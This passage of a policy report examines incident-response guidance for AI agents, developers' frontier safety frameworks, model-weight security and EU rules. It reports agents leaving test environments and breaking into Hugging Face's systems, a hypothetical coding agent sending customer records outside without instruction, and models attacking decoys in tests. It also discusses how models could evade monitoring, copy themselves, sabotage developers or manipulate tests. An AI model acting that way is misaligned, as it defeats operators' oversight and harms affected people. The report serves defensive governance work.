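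The guidance covers incidents in less detail. The agencies tell operators to prepare procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from the compromise of an agent, and to assign responsibility for errors. They do not say whom to notify when an uncompromised agent causes harm.

### Agent identity and industry guidance

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. In a concept paper published the same month, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence asked how organisations could apply existing identity and authorisation standards to agents.

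A company cannot tell what an agent did if the agent uses someone else's identity. If the invoice agent logs in with the finance manager's password, the logs record all its actions as the manager's, and the company cannot suspend the agent's access without locking the manager out. The six agencies therefore want each agent to have its own identity and an entry in a trusted register, and want organisations to deny access to unregistered agents. A separate identity makes an agent easier to trace and stop, but does not prevent it from misusing its access.

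OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a list of the ten main risks of agentic applications in December 2025. Most entries concern attacks, such as hijacking an agent's goal or corrupting its memory, but the tenth covers "rogue agents" that depart from their intended function or authorised scope. OWASP also recommends "least agency", which means giving an agent no more autonomy than its task needs. This goes beyond least privilege, which limits an agent's permissions, because two agents with the same permissions can differ in whether they must propose each step to a person before acting.

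In 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published MAESTRO, a method for identifying threats to an agent system. It divides the system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the surrounding network of other agents, and analysts look for threats within each layer and between layers. The Alliance's *AI Incident Response* (2026) argues that traditional playbooks, which are prepared steps for handling an incident, do not work well for autonomous AI. For malware, those steps often include wiping the infected computer and restoring it from a clean backup. That would help little with an agent that overstepped its limits on its own, because the same agent could do it again on the clean computer.

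### The definition of a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA published their key practices after a summer in which agents left test environments and reached real organisations, as Johnson reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). Under the agencies' definition, a control incident meets four conditions:

- one or more agents take significant actions;
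- neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed them to do so;
- the actions compromise policies, controls or security measures, whether explicit or implicit;
- the operator imposed those limits to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.

The incident can happen during development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation.

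The word "significant" excludes trivial oversteps, such as saving a harmless file in the wrong folder, but the agencies set no common threshold. Implicit limits count because no operator can write down every rule. A company that asks an agent to tidy a folder should not have to tell it not to email the contents to a competitor. If only explicit limits counted, a careless company could report no incidents because it had set no rules. But two managers may disagree about which limits were obvious.

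The condition on instructions excludes prompt injections and models with a deliberate backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the model misbehave when it receives a particular signal.

A control incident does not have to involve computer security. The agencies' examples include agents that move physical equipment, contact outsiders or make financial transactions without authority. The definition applies whether or not people could stop the agent, so an event can still be a control incident if an engineer ends it within seconds and reverses all its effects. Carlucci and colleagues would not call such an event loss of control.

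A control near-miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. For example, an engineer might discover that, for the past month, a coding agent has had permission to delete customers' records but has never used it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that near-misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows what failed once.

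Near-miss reports could also show how often a boundary stops an agent's attempts. Bouke's formula requires this figure, which is mostly missing from public evidence.

The agencies that wrote the guidance have not used "control incident" consistently. When NSA (2026) announced the practices, it described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". If an agent disables its monitoring during a test and does nothing else, the formal definition covers this, but the NSA's wording arguably does not, because nothing happened outside the test. If an agent obeys a prompt injection and publishes a user's files, the NSA's wording covers this, but the formal definition arguably does not. Organisations that intend to compare their figures should use the formal definition.

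### Ten practices in five stages

The agencies group their practices by the stages of managing an incident. The right-hand column applies them to a developer testing a new coding agent.

| Stage | Practices | At the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build the readiness of the organisation and its staff | The agent can reach only approved servers, and staff rehearse a shutdown |
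| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitoring | An alert reports contact with any other server, and staff regularly check that the alert works |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down the activity | Engineers stop the agent and save its logs |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Engineers correct the weakness and test the correction before they restart the agent |
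| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly | The developer contacts the server's owner, notifies the agencies and publishes an account |

The stages follow the Cybersecurity Framework with two changes. Prepare combines Govern, Identify and Protect, and Report is a separate stage rather than part of Respond.

The agencies also attach the framework's codes to individual recommendations, so a company that already uses the framework can see which outcomes apply. The recommendation to limit an agent's access to what its tasks need has the code PR.AA-05, which covers permissions and least privilege. The agencies also recommend that agents reach the network through a monitored gateway and, where possible, contact only destinations on an approved list. This recommendation has the code PR.IR-01, which covers protecting networks from unauthorised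 access and use. The recommendation to have a way to block or terminate an agent quickly has the code RS.MI-01, which covers containing incidents.

These links support the view that much of agent security is ordinary security. Of the ten recommendations on technical controls, nine refer to existing guidance. The tenth is to give agents instructions that clearly state the task and its limits, which an accounting program would not need. This is a weak safeguard by itself, because the agent may misunderstand the instructions or fail to follow them.

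Other recommendations apply familiar outcomes to new problems. The agencies advise developers to discard a computing environment after one task where possible (single-use infrastructure), so that nothing an agent leaves there can affect the next run. They also recommend limiting communication between agents to prevent unauthorised coordination.

The recommendation most relevant to severe loss of control is that developers identify and restrict the ways an agent's activity could continue after its task ends. They should pay particular attention to copies of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to any running of the model without monitoring. A developer can shut down an agent on its own computers but may not know where to find a copy running on someone else's.

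Organisations should prepare their staff with drills that include detection, recovery and reporting. They should also open a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Someone outside the organisation whose server an agent has contacted may notice the incident before the developer does, and without such a channel their warning could end up in a general customer-service inbox.

The agencies' advice on monitoring conflicts with current practice. Johnson reports that they caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI to do this during tests because of the volume of data. Developers still need AI monitors because people cannot read everything. But these monitors can fail in the same way as the agent, so developers also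 need fixed technical limits and people who check a sample of the records.

According to Hoefer's summary, after an incident the organisation should reconstruct what the agent did from logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause and write an after-action report. It should then strengthen its controls before resuming. Johnson adds that the agencies want senior executives who know the risks to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. Engineers working to a deadline are poorly placed to decide alone whether to stop a test.

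### A coding agent sends out customer records

Suppose a software company uses a coding agent to repair its billing program. The agent can read a database of real customer records, and the company has told it to exchange data only with company servers. An alert then shows that a file with 4,000 customers' records has gone to an outside server.

At first the staff do not know why this happened, and they do not need to. They stop the agent, suspend its account, save the logs and ask the server's owner to delete the file before looking for the cause.

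In one version of the story, the logs show that the agent had read a web page where an attacker had hidden an instruction to send the records. In the other, nobody had instructed the agent to send them, and it sent the file to an outside testing service while checking its repair.

| | Prompt injection | No instruction from anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Cybersecurity incident; the agencies do not treat the injected action as the primary cause of a control incident | Control incident and also a cybersecurity incident, because the agent exposed confidential records without authority |
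| Who responds | The security team, which investigates the attacker and looks for other agents that read the page | The security team with the staff responsible for the agent, who also involve the model's developer |
| What they fix | How the agent handles outside material, and its access to data and servers | The agent's access, instructions and monitoring, and possibly the model itself |
| Who is told | Affected customers, regulators where the law requires it, the page's owner and, voluntarily, CISA | Affected customers, regulators where the law requires it, the testing service and, under the voluntary practices, the government and the public |

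The six agencies' May guidance makes no such distinction, and prevention does not require one. If the company had required a person to approve any transfer of data to a new destination, that rule would probably have stopped the file from being sent in both versions.

The classification changes if the company blocks the transfer. The event would then be a failed attack if an attacker was involved. Otherwise, it would probably be a near-miss, which the agencies would want to hear about.

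A case is harder to classify when the instruction comes from someone who means no harm. Suppose the agent read a supplier's help page that invited human customers to upload their files for support, and it uploaded files. Because the supplier is neither the operator nor an adversary, the agencies' definition, read literally, makes the upload uninstructed and the event a control incident, even though the agent followed an instruction. Investigators would therefore have to find out what the agent read and whether whoever wrote it meant harm.

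### Reporting attacks and reporting agents

Before October 2026, CISA's main guidance on sharing information about AI incidents was its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook of January 2025. The playbook explains how companies that develop, supply or use AI can voluntarily share information about attacks and vulnerabilities with CISA and its partners. It provides checklists of what to share and describes how CISA analyses the information and warns others. The six agencies still recommended it in May 2026 as a model for collaboration.

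The playbook fits the prompt injection well. The company can describe the malicious page and give the address of the attacker's server, and CISA can pass these details on so that other companies can block them. The other version of the story has no attacker or malicious server. Other companies would need to know which model the agent used, what task and permissions it had, and which safeguard failed, so that they could check whether their own agents had done the same.

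The October practices therefore fill a gap in the playbook but do not replace it. An agent that leaks data without instructions causes both kinds of incident, so its operator may have to write two reports on the same event. Reports may soon have another recipient. Hoefer reports that in October the White House's AI task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for developers to flag breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government. That process would cover both attacks and agents that cross their limits. If companies could use a single form with a question about whether anyone had instructed the agent, they would not have to choose a reporting channel before they knew the answer.

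### Limits of the practices

All ten practices are voluntary. One argument for this is that the agencies expect new technical solutions to change the details, and they can revise advice faster than a legislature can amend a law. But voluntary reporting works poorly, because a company that has handled an incident badly has the most to teach others and also the strongest reason to keep quiet. Hoefer points out that a candid report can show what engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, which would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. He cites work by the think tank GovAI that recommends finding ways to encourage early and candid reports.

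The definition also lets a company make decisions that suit itself. It can call an event insignificant, or attribute it to prompt injection on thin evidence, and outsiders may not see the logs. The agencies' advice to work with independent auditors would help if the auditors could examine incidents the company chose not to report.

A common severity scale would reduce this freedom, but NIST, NSA and CISA leave it to future work. For now, they tell each organisation to set its own criteria and scores, and note that severity may affect which practices apply. Suppose agents at two developers each send a harmless test file to an outside server. One developer rates the event two out of five and closes the case, while the other rates it four and notifies the government. Both could say they followed the practices, but the agencies would know of only one event. Incident counts from different companies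 can't be reliably compared until the companies use the same scale.

The agencies write mainly for developers and evaluators, and focus especially on models that are not yet in public use or have reduced safeguards, as Hale notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026). This was a reasonable place to start after the summer's incidents, because developers sometimes weaken a model's safeguards to test what it can do, which can make a test riskier than ordinary use.

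But wide deployment puts agents in organisations that did not build them. The NSA strongly encourages all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices, including those outside the agencies' main audience. A ten-person firm can easily follow some of the advice, such as limiting an agent's permissions, keeping a list of approved servers and deciding who will switch the agent off. It is unlikely to have a team that can trace the root cause of a model's behaviour. People outside the organisation that runs the agent have even less information, and Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that the guidance leaves victims exposed.

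NIST lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as another subject for future work. This division matters in the coding agent's case because the software company has the logs of what the agent did that afternoon, but only the model's developer can change the model, and only the developer is likely to know whether other customers have reported the same behaviour.

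## Developers' own frameworks: capability thresholds and protection of model weights

Only a model's developer can test it before anyone else uses it, change its training or decide not to release it. Leading developers describe how they will do these things in frontier safety frameworks, published plans for detecting dangerous capabilities in their most advanced models and deciding what safeguards those capabilities require. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Companies wrote these frameworks voluntarily, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them.

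### From a named risk to a release decision

In most frameworks, the developer names a risk, sets a capability threshold (a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards), tests its models against the threshold, applies the safeguards and decides whether to go ahead. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company placed at its highest level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI fully tracks a risk only if the path to such harm is plausible, the relevant ability is measurable, the danger did not exist before advanced AI, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three risks currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

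Each of the three has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computers. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

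Testing combines automated benchmarks with expert judgement. The tests have to bring out everything a model can do, since a dangerous model can look safe if testers make too little effort. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists this requirement among the features that developers' policies share. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical level. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did.

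A model rated High needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the safeguards had to cover both criminals using the model and the model taking harmful actions by itself. In tests where people tried to talk the model out of its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got past these refusals, OpenAI also uses separate detectors and limits access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

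To test for the second danger, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and watched whether they attacked decoy targets instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in products, tried to attack the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none. This is a large improvement, although such tests can miss rare misbehaviour.

The decision passes through three groups. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

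### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. In August, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also stopped some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks. It held back its largest training run until 28 August, while smaller runs continued under stricter controls.

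OpenAI would probably not have accepted these costly delays if it didn't take its framework seriously. But by the time it formally placed Astra at the Critical level, it had already judged the safeguards to be sufficient. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, chose when to announce the result and assessed its own safeguards, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it would have taken the same steps without the halting rule.

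A threshold also offers little protection if the developer underestimates a model. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards in its products at the time, which it had not applied to this experiment, would have prevented the incident.

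OpenAI has since moved some of its checks to an earlier stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company aspires to turn this documentation into a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use. It is also preparing a broader framework. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: isolated environments during research, close monitoring when employees use a model, and protection against misuse and misbehaviour once customers have it.

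### Anthropic's thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since July. It has four thresholds:

- a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
- a model that replaces the rare experts needed to develop new ones;
- a widely trusted AI system that could sabotage its developer's work in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely;
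- a model that automates, or dramatically speeds up, the work of large research teams.

Anthropic's framework has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. A model with exactly Astra's abilities would cross OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but that alone would not put it over any of Anthropic's thresholds.

The fourth threshold shows how hard it is to define a concern in measurable terms. For now, Anthropic applies it only to AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, which together makes training 3 × 3 = 9 times more effective. At double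 the pace, two years of progress would fit into one, making training 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective.

In July Anthropic clarified that it would not treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools made research much faster but other causes slowed it down, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Its reason is that it wants to detect a self-reinforcing acceleration. This reading is coherent, but it means AI could be doing most of the work of AI research before the second test applies.

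Thresholds for autonomy have also become less binding. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive independently. In 2024 Anthropic turned it into a "checkpoint" that leads to more tests but does not automatically require stronger protection, saying that these abilities did not warrant the next level of safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI similarly moved independent replication from a tracked risk to a research topic. Both companies gave reasons, but outsiders who had relied on the original thresholds would have seen the rules change as models improved.

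In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out had become more difficult and subjective. It still published an analysis of the risk of sabotage. Under its present policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it presents evidence and arguments about whether the risks are acceptable and justified by the benefits. This gives outside reviewers more to examine than a bare statement that a model has passed.

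### RAND's five security levels

Most frameworks also require protection for model weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and remove its safeguards. In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for weights, each defined by the strongest attacker it is likely to withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
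|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for an easy opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state cyber agency on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states, for which the theft is a top priority | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

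Defining the levels by the attackers a company can withstand avoids a common weakness of checklists, which a company can complete while leaving an easy way in. However, nobody can directly observe whether a company has reached SL4. Staged attacks can show that it has not, but few testers can imitate a state agency that spends a year on one target.

RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024 and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it. Between then and April 2026, Anthropic launched what it calls "moonshot" research projects to find unconventional ways to protect its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers. These projects are work towards something like SL5, but they are at an early stage and a long way from securing a company's data centres.

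Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could help create new biological weapons or automate research, but it does not promise to reach that level on its own. It also suggests that the standard would be somewhat easier to meet under a credible common safety regime, because developers would not have to treat one another as potential thieves.

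The companies' statements about their present security are difficult to compare. Anthropic promises to maintain the ASL-3 protections it introduced in 2025, but its policy does not equate them with a RAND level. In May 2025 it did not require those protections to stop sophisticated insiders, so the standard did not cover every attacker covered by RAND's SL3. OpenAI likewise requires controls that meet its own High standard.

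Google DeepMind used RAND's scale more directly in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended that the industry adopt SL2 for models that could seriously help attackers, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. It did not say that Google had reached those levels. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of Grok, said its security could prevent a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing its model, which would be SL3 at most. None of the four frameworks states that its developer meets SL4 or SL5.

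### Keeping thieves out and keeping a model in

A company that protects its weights well cannot necessarily contain its models, as Anthropic's reasoning in 2025 shows. It excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 covers, partly because the dangers of AI research models generally did not depend on stolen weights. The main concern was that a model would sabotage the company from within, which it could do without stealing anything.

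The two tasks share some measures. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists model weight security, isolated environments and reviews of code changes among the measures that can block a misbehaving model. The first five measures in the table below come from protections that Anthropic and OpenAI have described, and the last is a common way to reduce the risk from employees.

| Measure | Against someone stealing the weights | Against a model already inside |
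|---|---|---|
| Limit the amount of outgoing data | Makes copying slow enough to notice | Makes it harder for the model to copy itself, but lets small harmful messages through |
| Block or restrict internet access | Closes the route to the thief's computer | Stops the model from reaching outside systems |
| Require several people to approve access to the weights | Makes one stolen account insufficient | Protects the weights, but not the other data and tools the model may use |
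| Isolate the programs a model runs | Limits what an intruder can reach from one program | Limits what the model can reach |
| Monitor the model's reasoning and actions | Helps mainly if the thief uses the model | Detects misbehaviour while there may be time to stop it |
| Vet staff | Reduces theft by employees and spies | Does almost nothing |

Limits on outgoing data are the clearest example of a measure that helps against both weight theft and loss of control. If the weights take up one terabyte and the developer allows only ten gigabytes a day to leave the computers that hold them, copying everything would take a hundred days, long enough for someone to notice. The limit works just as well if the model itself is doing the copying. But a damaging command to another company's server may take less than a kilobyte. To prevent that, the developer has to control where data goes as well as how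 much leaves.

In August, OpenAI tightened both kinds of protection. It strengthened the encryption of weights, restricted the network and set up isolation so that one compromised program could not reach the internet by itself. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company went further in October and ended internet access for frontier models during training. This is a strong measure against an agent that oversteps its limits in the laboratory, but it is much less practical for customers, many of whom use agents because they can work online.

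Other weight protections do little to contain a model. The security plans on Anthropic's policy page include searching its offices for listening devices, buying employees' computers directly from trusted manufacturers, and setting up decoys that look like model weights. The first two could stop a spy, but an AI agent working through its normal account would not encounter them. The decoys might expose an agent that went looking for weights, but not one that deleted records or contacted strangers.

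For more advanced models, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, among whom it counts its own AI systems. This is a sensible extension of insider security, but the AI doing the checking can make the same mistakes as the AI it checks, and the logs help only if someone acts on them in time.

OpenAI's detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text it produces at each step, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI's published target is to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent might therefore continue for up to an hour after being flagged, even if everybody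 met the targets. That may be acceptable for a training run without internet access, but it is far too slow for an agent that can delete a customer's database in seconds. For released versions of Astra, OpenAI uses monitoring that can stop suspicious activity automatically.

OpenAI estimates that such monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. A developer under commercial pressure might monitor only the models it already considers dangerous, which is how the agents in the Hugging Face incident went unmonitored.

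### Where loss of control fits

The frameworks treat loss of control in different ways. The entries for Google DeepMind and xAI describe their 2025 versions.

| Developer | How the framework covers loss of control | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A threshold of its own, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Anthropic analyses the risk and its safeguards in risk reports |
| OpenAI | Mainly as part of cyber and self-improvement risks; independent action is a research topic | A High cyber model needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
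| Google DeepMind | Exploratory thresholds for models that could reason their way around human control | Automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning at first, with research on what to do later |
| xAI | A named risk, judged largely by a test of honesty | The model must be dishonest in fewer than half of the test cases |

"Misaligned" describes a model that pursues goals or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic's threshold depends on how people use such a model as well as on what it can do. The model must have extensive access to sensitive assets, people must rely on it heavily, and it must be at least moderately able to act independently and deceive. This fits the risk better than a benchmark score, because the same model might cross the threshold inside Anthropic, where it could influence the training of its successors, but not in a shop that uses it to answer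 emails.

However, the threshold covers only sabotage that would irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a global catastrophe. Most control incidents, in which an agent breaches its limits without being told to, would be far too small to meet it. A company that rents the model still has to set its own limits on payments, deletions and contact with outsiders.

Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that such sabotage will not happen. At first, the argument can rely on what the model is unable to do. Once models become too capable for this argument to hold, developers need to combine monitoring, access limits, and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, partly because future models may recognise and manipulate the tests.

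OpenAI's framework addresses the problem less directly. It includes a model's ability to evade isolation and monitoring under cybersecurity, because such a model would undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the attention to misalignment during internal use as a marked improvement on the previous version. But it called the proposed safeguards inadequate and criticized OpenAI for not specifying how confident it had to be in them. The requirement also applies to "large-scale internal deployment", which may not include a limited test, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident were being tested.

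A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, gives loss of control its own risk tier alongside cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore classifies the same danger in two ways. The revision it promised in August would be a good opportunity to combine them.

Of the four frameworks, xAI's covers loss of control least thoroughly. Its honesty test, MASK, checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe. Honesty matters for control because people cannot supervise a system that lies to them, but a model that is honest in conversation can still exceed its permissions when given tools. The framework's limit of one dishonest answer in two is also very lenient. Google DeepMind's framework addresses loss of control more directly, although it depends on the model writing down reasoning that a monitor can understand.

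### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy contained a firmer commitment than any of these. As GovAI's analysis explains, the company would pause development and deployment of its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next capability level. This commitment applied regardless of what competitors did. On 24 February, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment.

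Anthropic's main reason was that the risk depends on all developers. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened, but considered it likely enough to prepare for. It also found lists of future safeguards too rigid, and now prefers to ask what a developer must be able to argue about its models' safety.

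The security levels partly support this argument. If SL5 requires help from the state, a company that promised to reach it alone might have to stop indefinitely through no fault of its own. Anthropic was also not the first to make its rules depend on competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

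But the argument is weaker for a leading company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. If the leader stops, its rivals no longer have to chase its latest model, so some may slow down too. A promise that applies only when competitors behave well also stops applying just when commercial pressure is greatest. The organisers of a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" gave the February decision as one of their reasons. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

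Anthropic did keep some conditional commitments. They apply only to models that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safeguards, it will delay as needed until its own are at least as good.

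A situation between these cases seems quite likely, where several companies are close together and at least one has weak or unproven safeguards. Anthropic has not committed to delaying in that situation, although it says it would strongly consider it. If it continues largely because others would create the risk anyway, its board and the trust that appoints most of the board must approve the risk report. This is a real internal check, but outsiders still have no point at which they know the company will stop.

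Anthropic has since shown that it can slow down without a binding promise. In November Techkoll, citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had activated part of its policy. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Lotz (2026) also reported a delay in training in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei argues for a slower pace of AI development but still considers a general halt neither feasible nor desirable.

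The November pause is evidence that Anthropic did not give up caution in February. But Anthropic decides how long the pause lasts and the conditions for ending it. Under the old policy, a rival, customer or regulator could at least have asked whether the company had met a published rule.

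## Laws and agreements that make safeguards binding

A developer can withdraw a rule it wrote for itself, as Anthropic did in February. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that make some developers' promises legally binding. Six companies also signed an agreement with President Trump in September 2026, but it is not legally binding. The rules already in effect apply mainly to the companies that develop the most capable models. Organisations that only use agents have few specific duties so far.

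| Rule | Who is bound | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Companies that supply the models in the EU | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that supply or use the systems | National authorities | The same | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
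| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed it | Nobody | None | Signed; first deadlines on 31 December |

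### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act places special duties on suppliers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable that their failures could do harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the supplier to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The supplier must also adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

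The Act does not define "adequate". The details are in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that declines must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

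Every company that signs the chapter must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. This is close to Carlucci and colleagues' definition, since it depends on whether people can still intervene. But the Code's definition applies only to risks on a systemic scale, so it doesn't cover an agent that issues an unauthorised $200 refund.

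The assessment follows mostly the same steps as a developer's own framework, and the company still chooses how much of each risk is acceptable. But if a model's risk exceeds that level, the company must reduce the risk or withhold, restrict or withdraw the model. The company also sends the AI Office a report on each model it releases, so a regulator reads its reasoning and can challenge it.

On security, the company must name the attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders and outsiders without state backing, roughly the attackers in RAND's SL3. It must also keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased model weights, which would help it find all the copies in an emergency. The measures against insiders include isolating the models, and they expressly cover models that copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work. A developer that follows the Code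 therefore has to treat its own model as a possible insider, which the draft standard prEN 18282 does not require.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order changes and take a model off the EU market. It can also impose fines, up to a maximum of €600 million for a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion.

### High-risk systems and the postponement

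The Act's other main set of security duties applies to systems with high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, assessing people for loans, and running critical infrastructure. Article 15 requires suppliers to protect these systems against outsiders who exploit their weaknesses. Article 14 requires suppliers to design them so that people can oversee and stop them. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign competent staff to oversee it and must tell the supplier about serious incidents.

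These duties would have applied from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as lifts (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The delay gives the standards bodies time to finish prEN 18282, but until 2 December 2027 no part of the Act requires a bank to be able to stop its lending system.

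Many agents will never come under these rules. For example, the imaginary company's invoice agent is probably not high-risk, no matter how much money it can move, because it pays suppliers and makes no decisions about people's jobs or credit.

### California and New York

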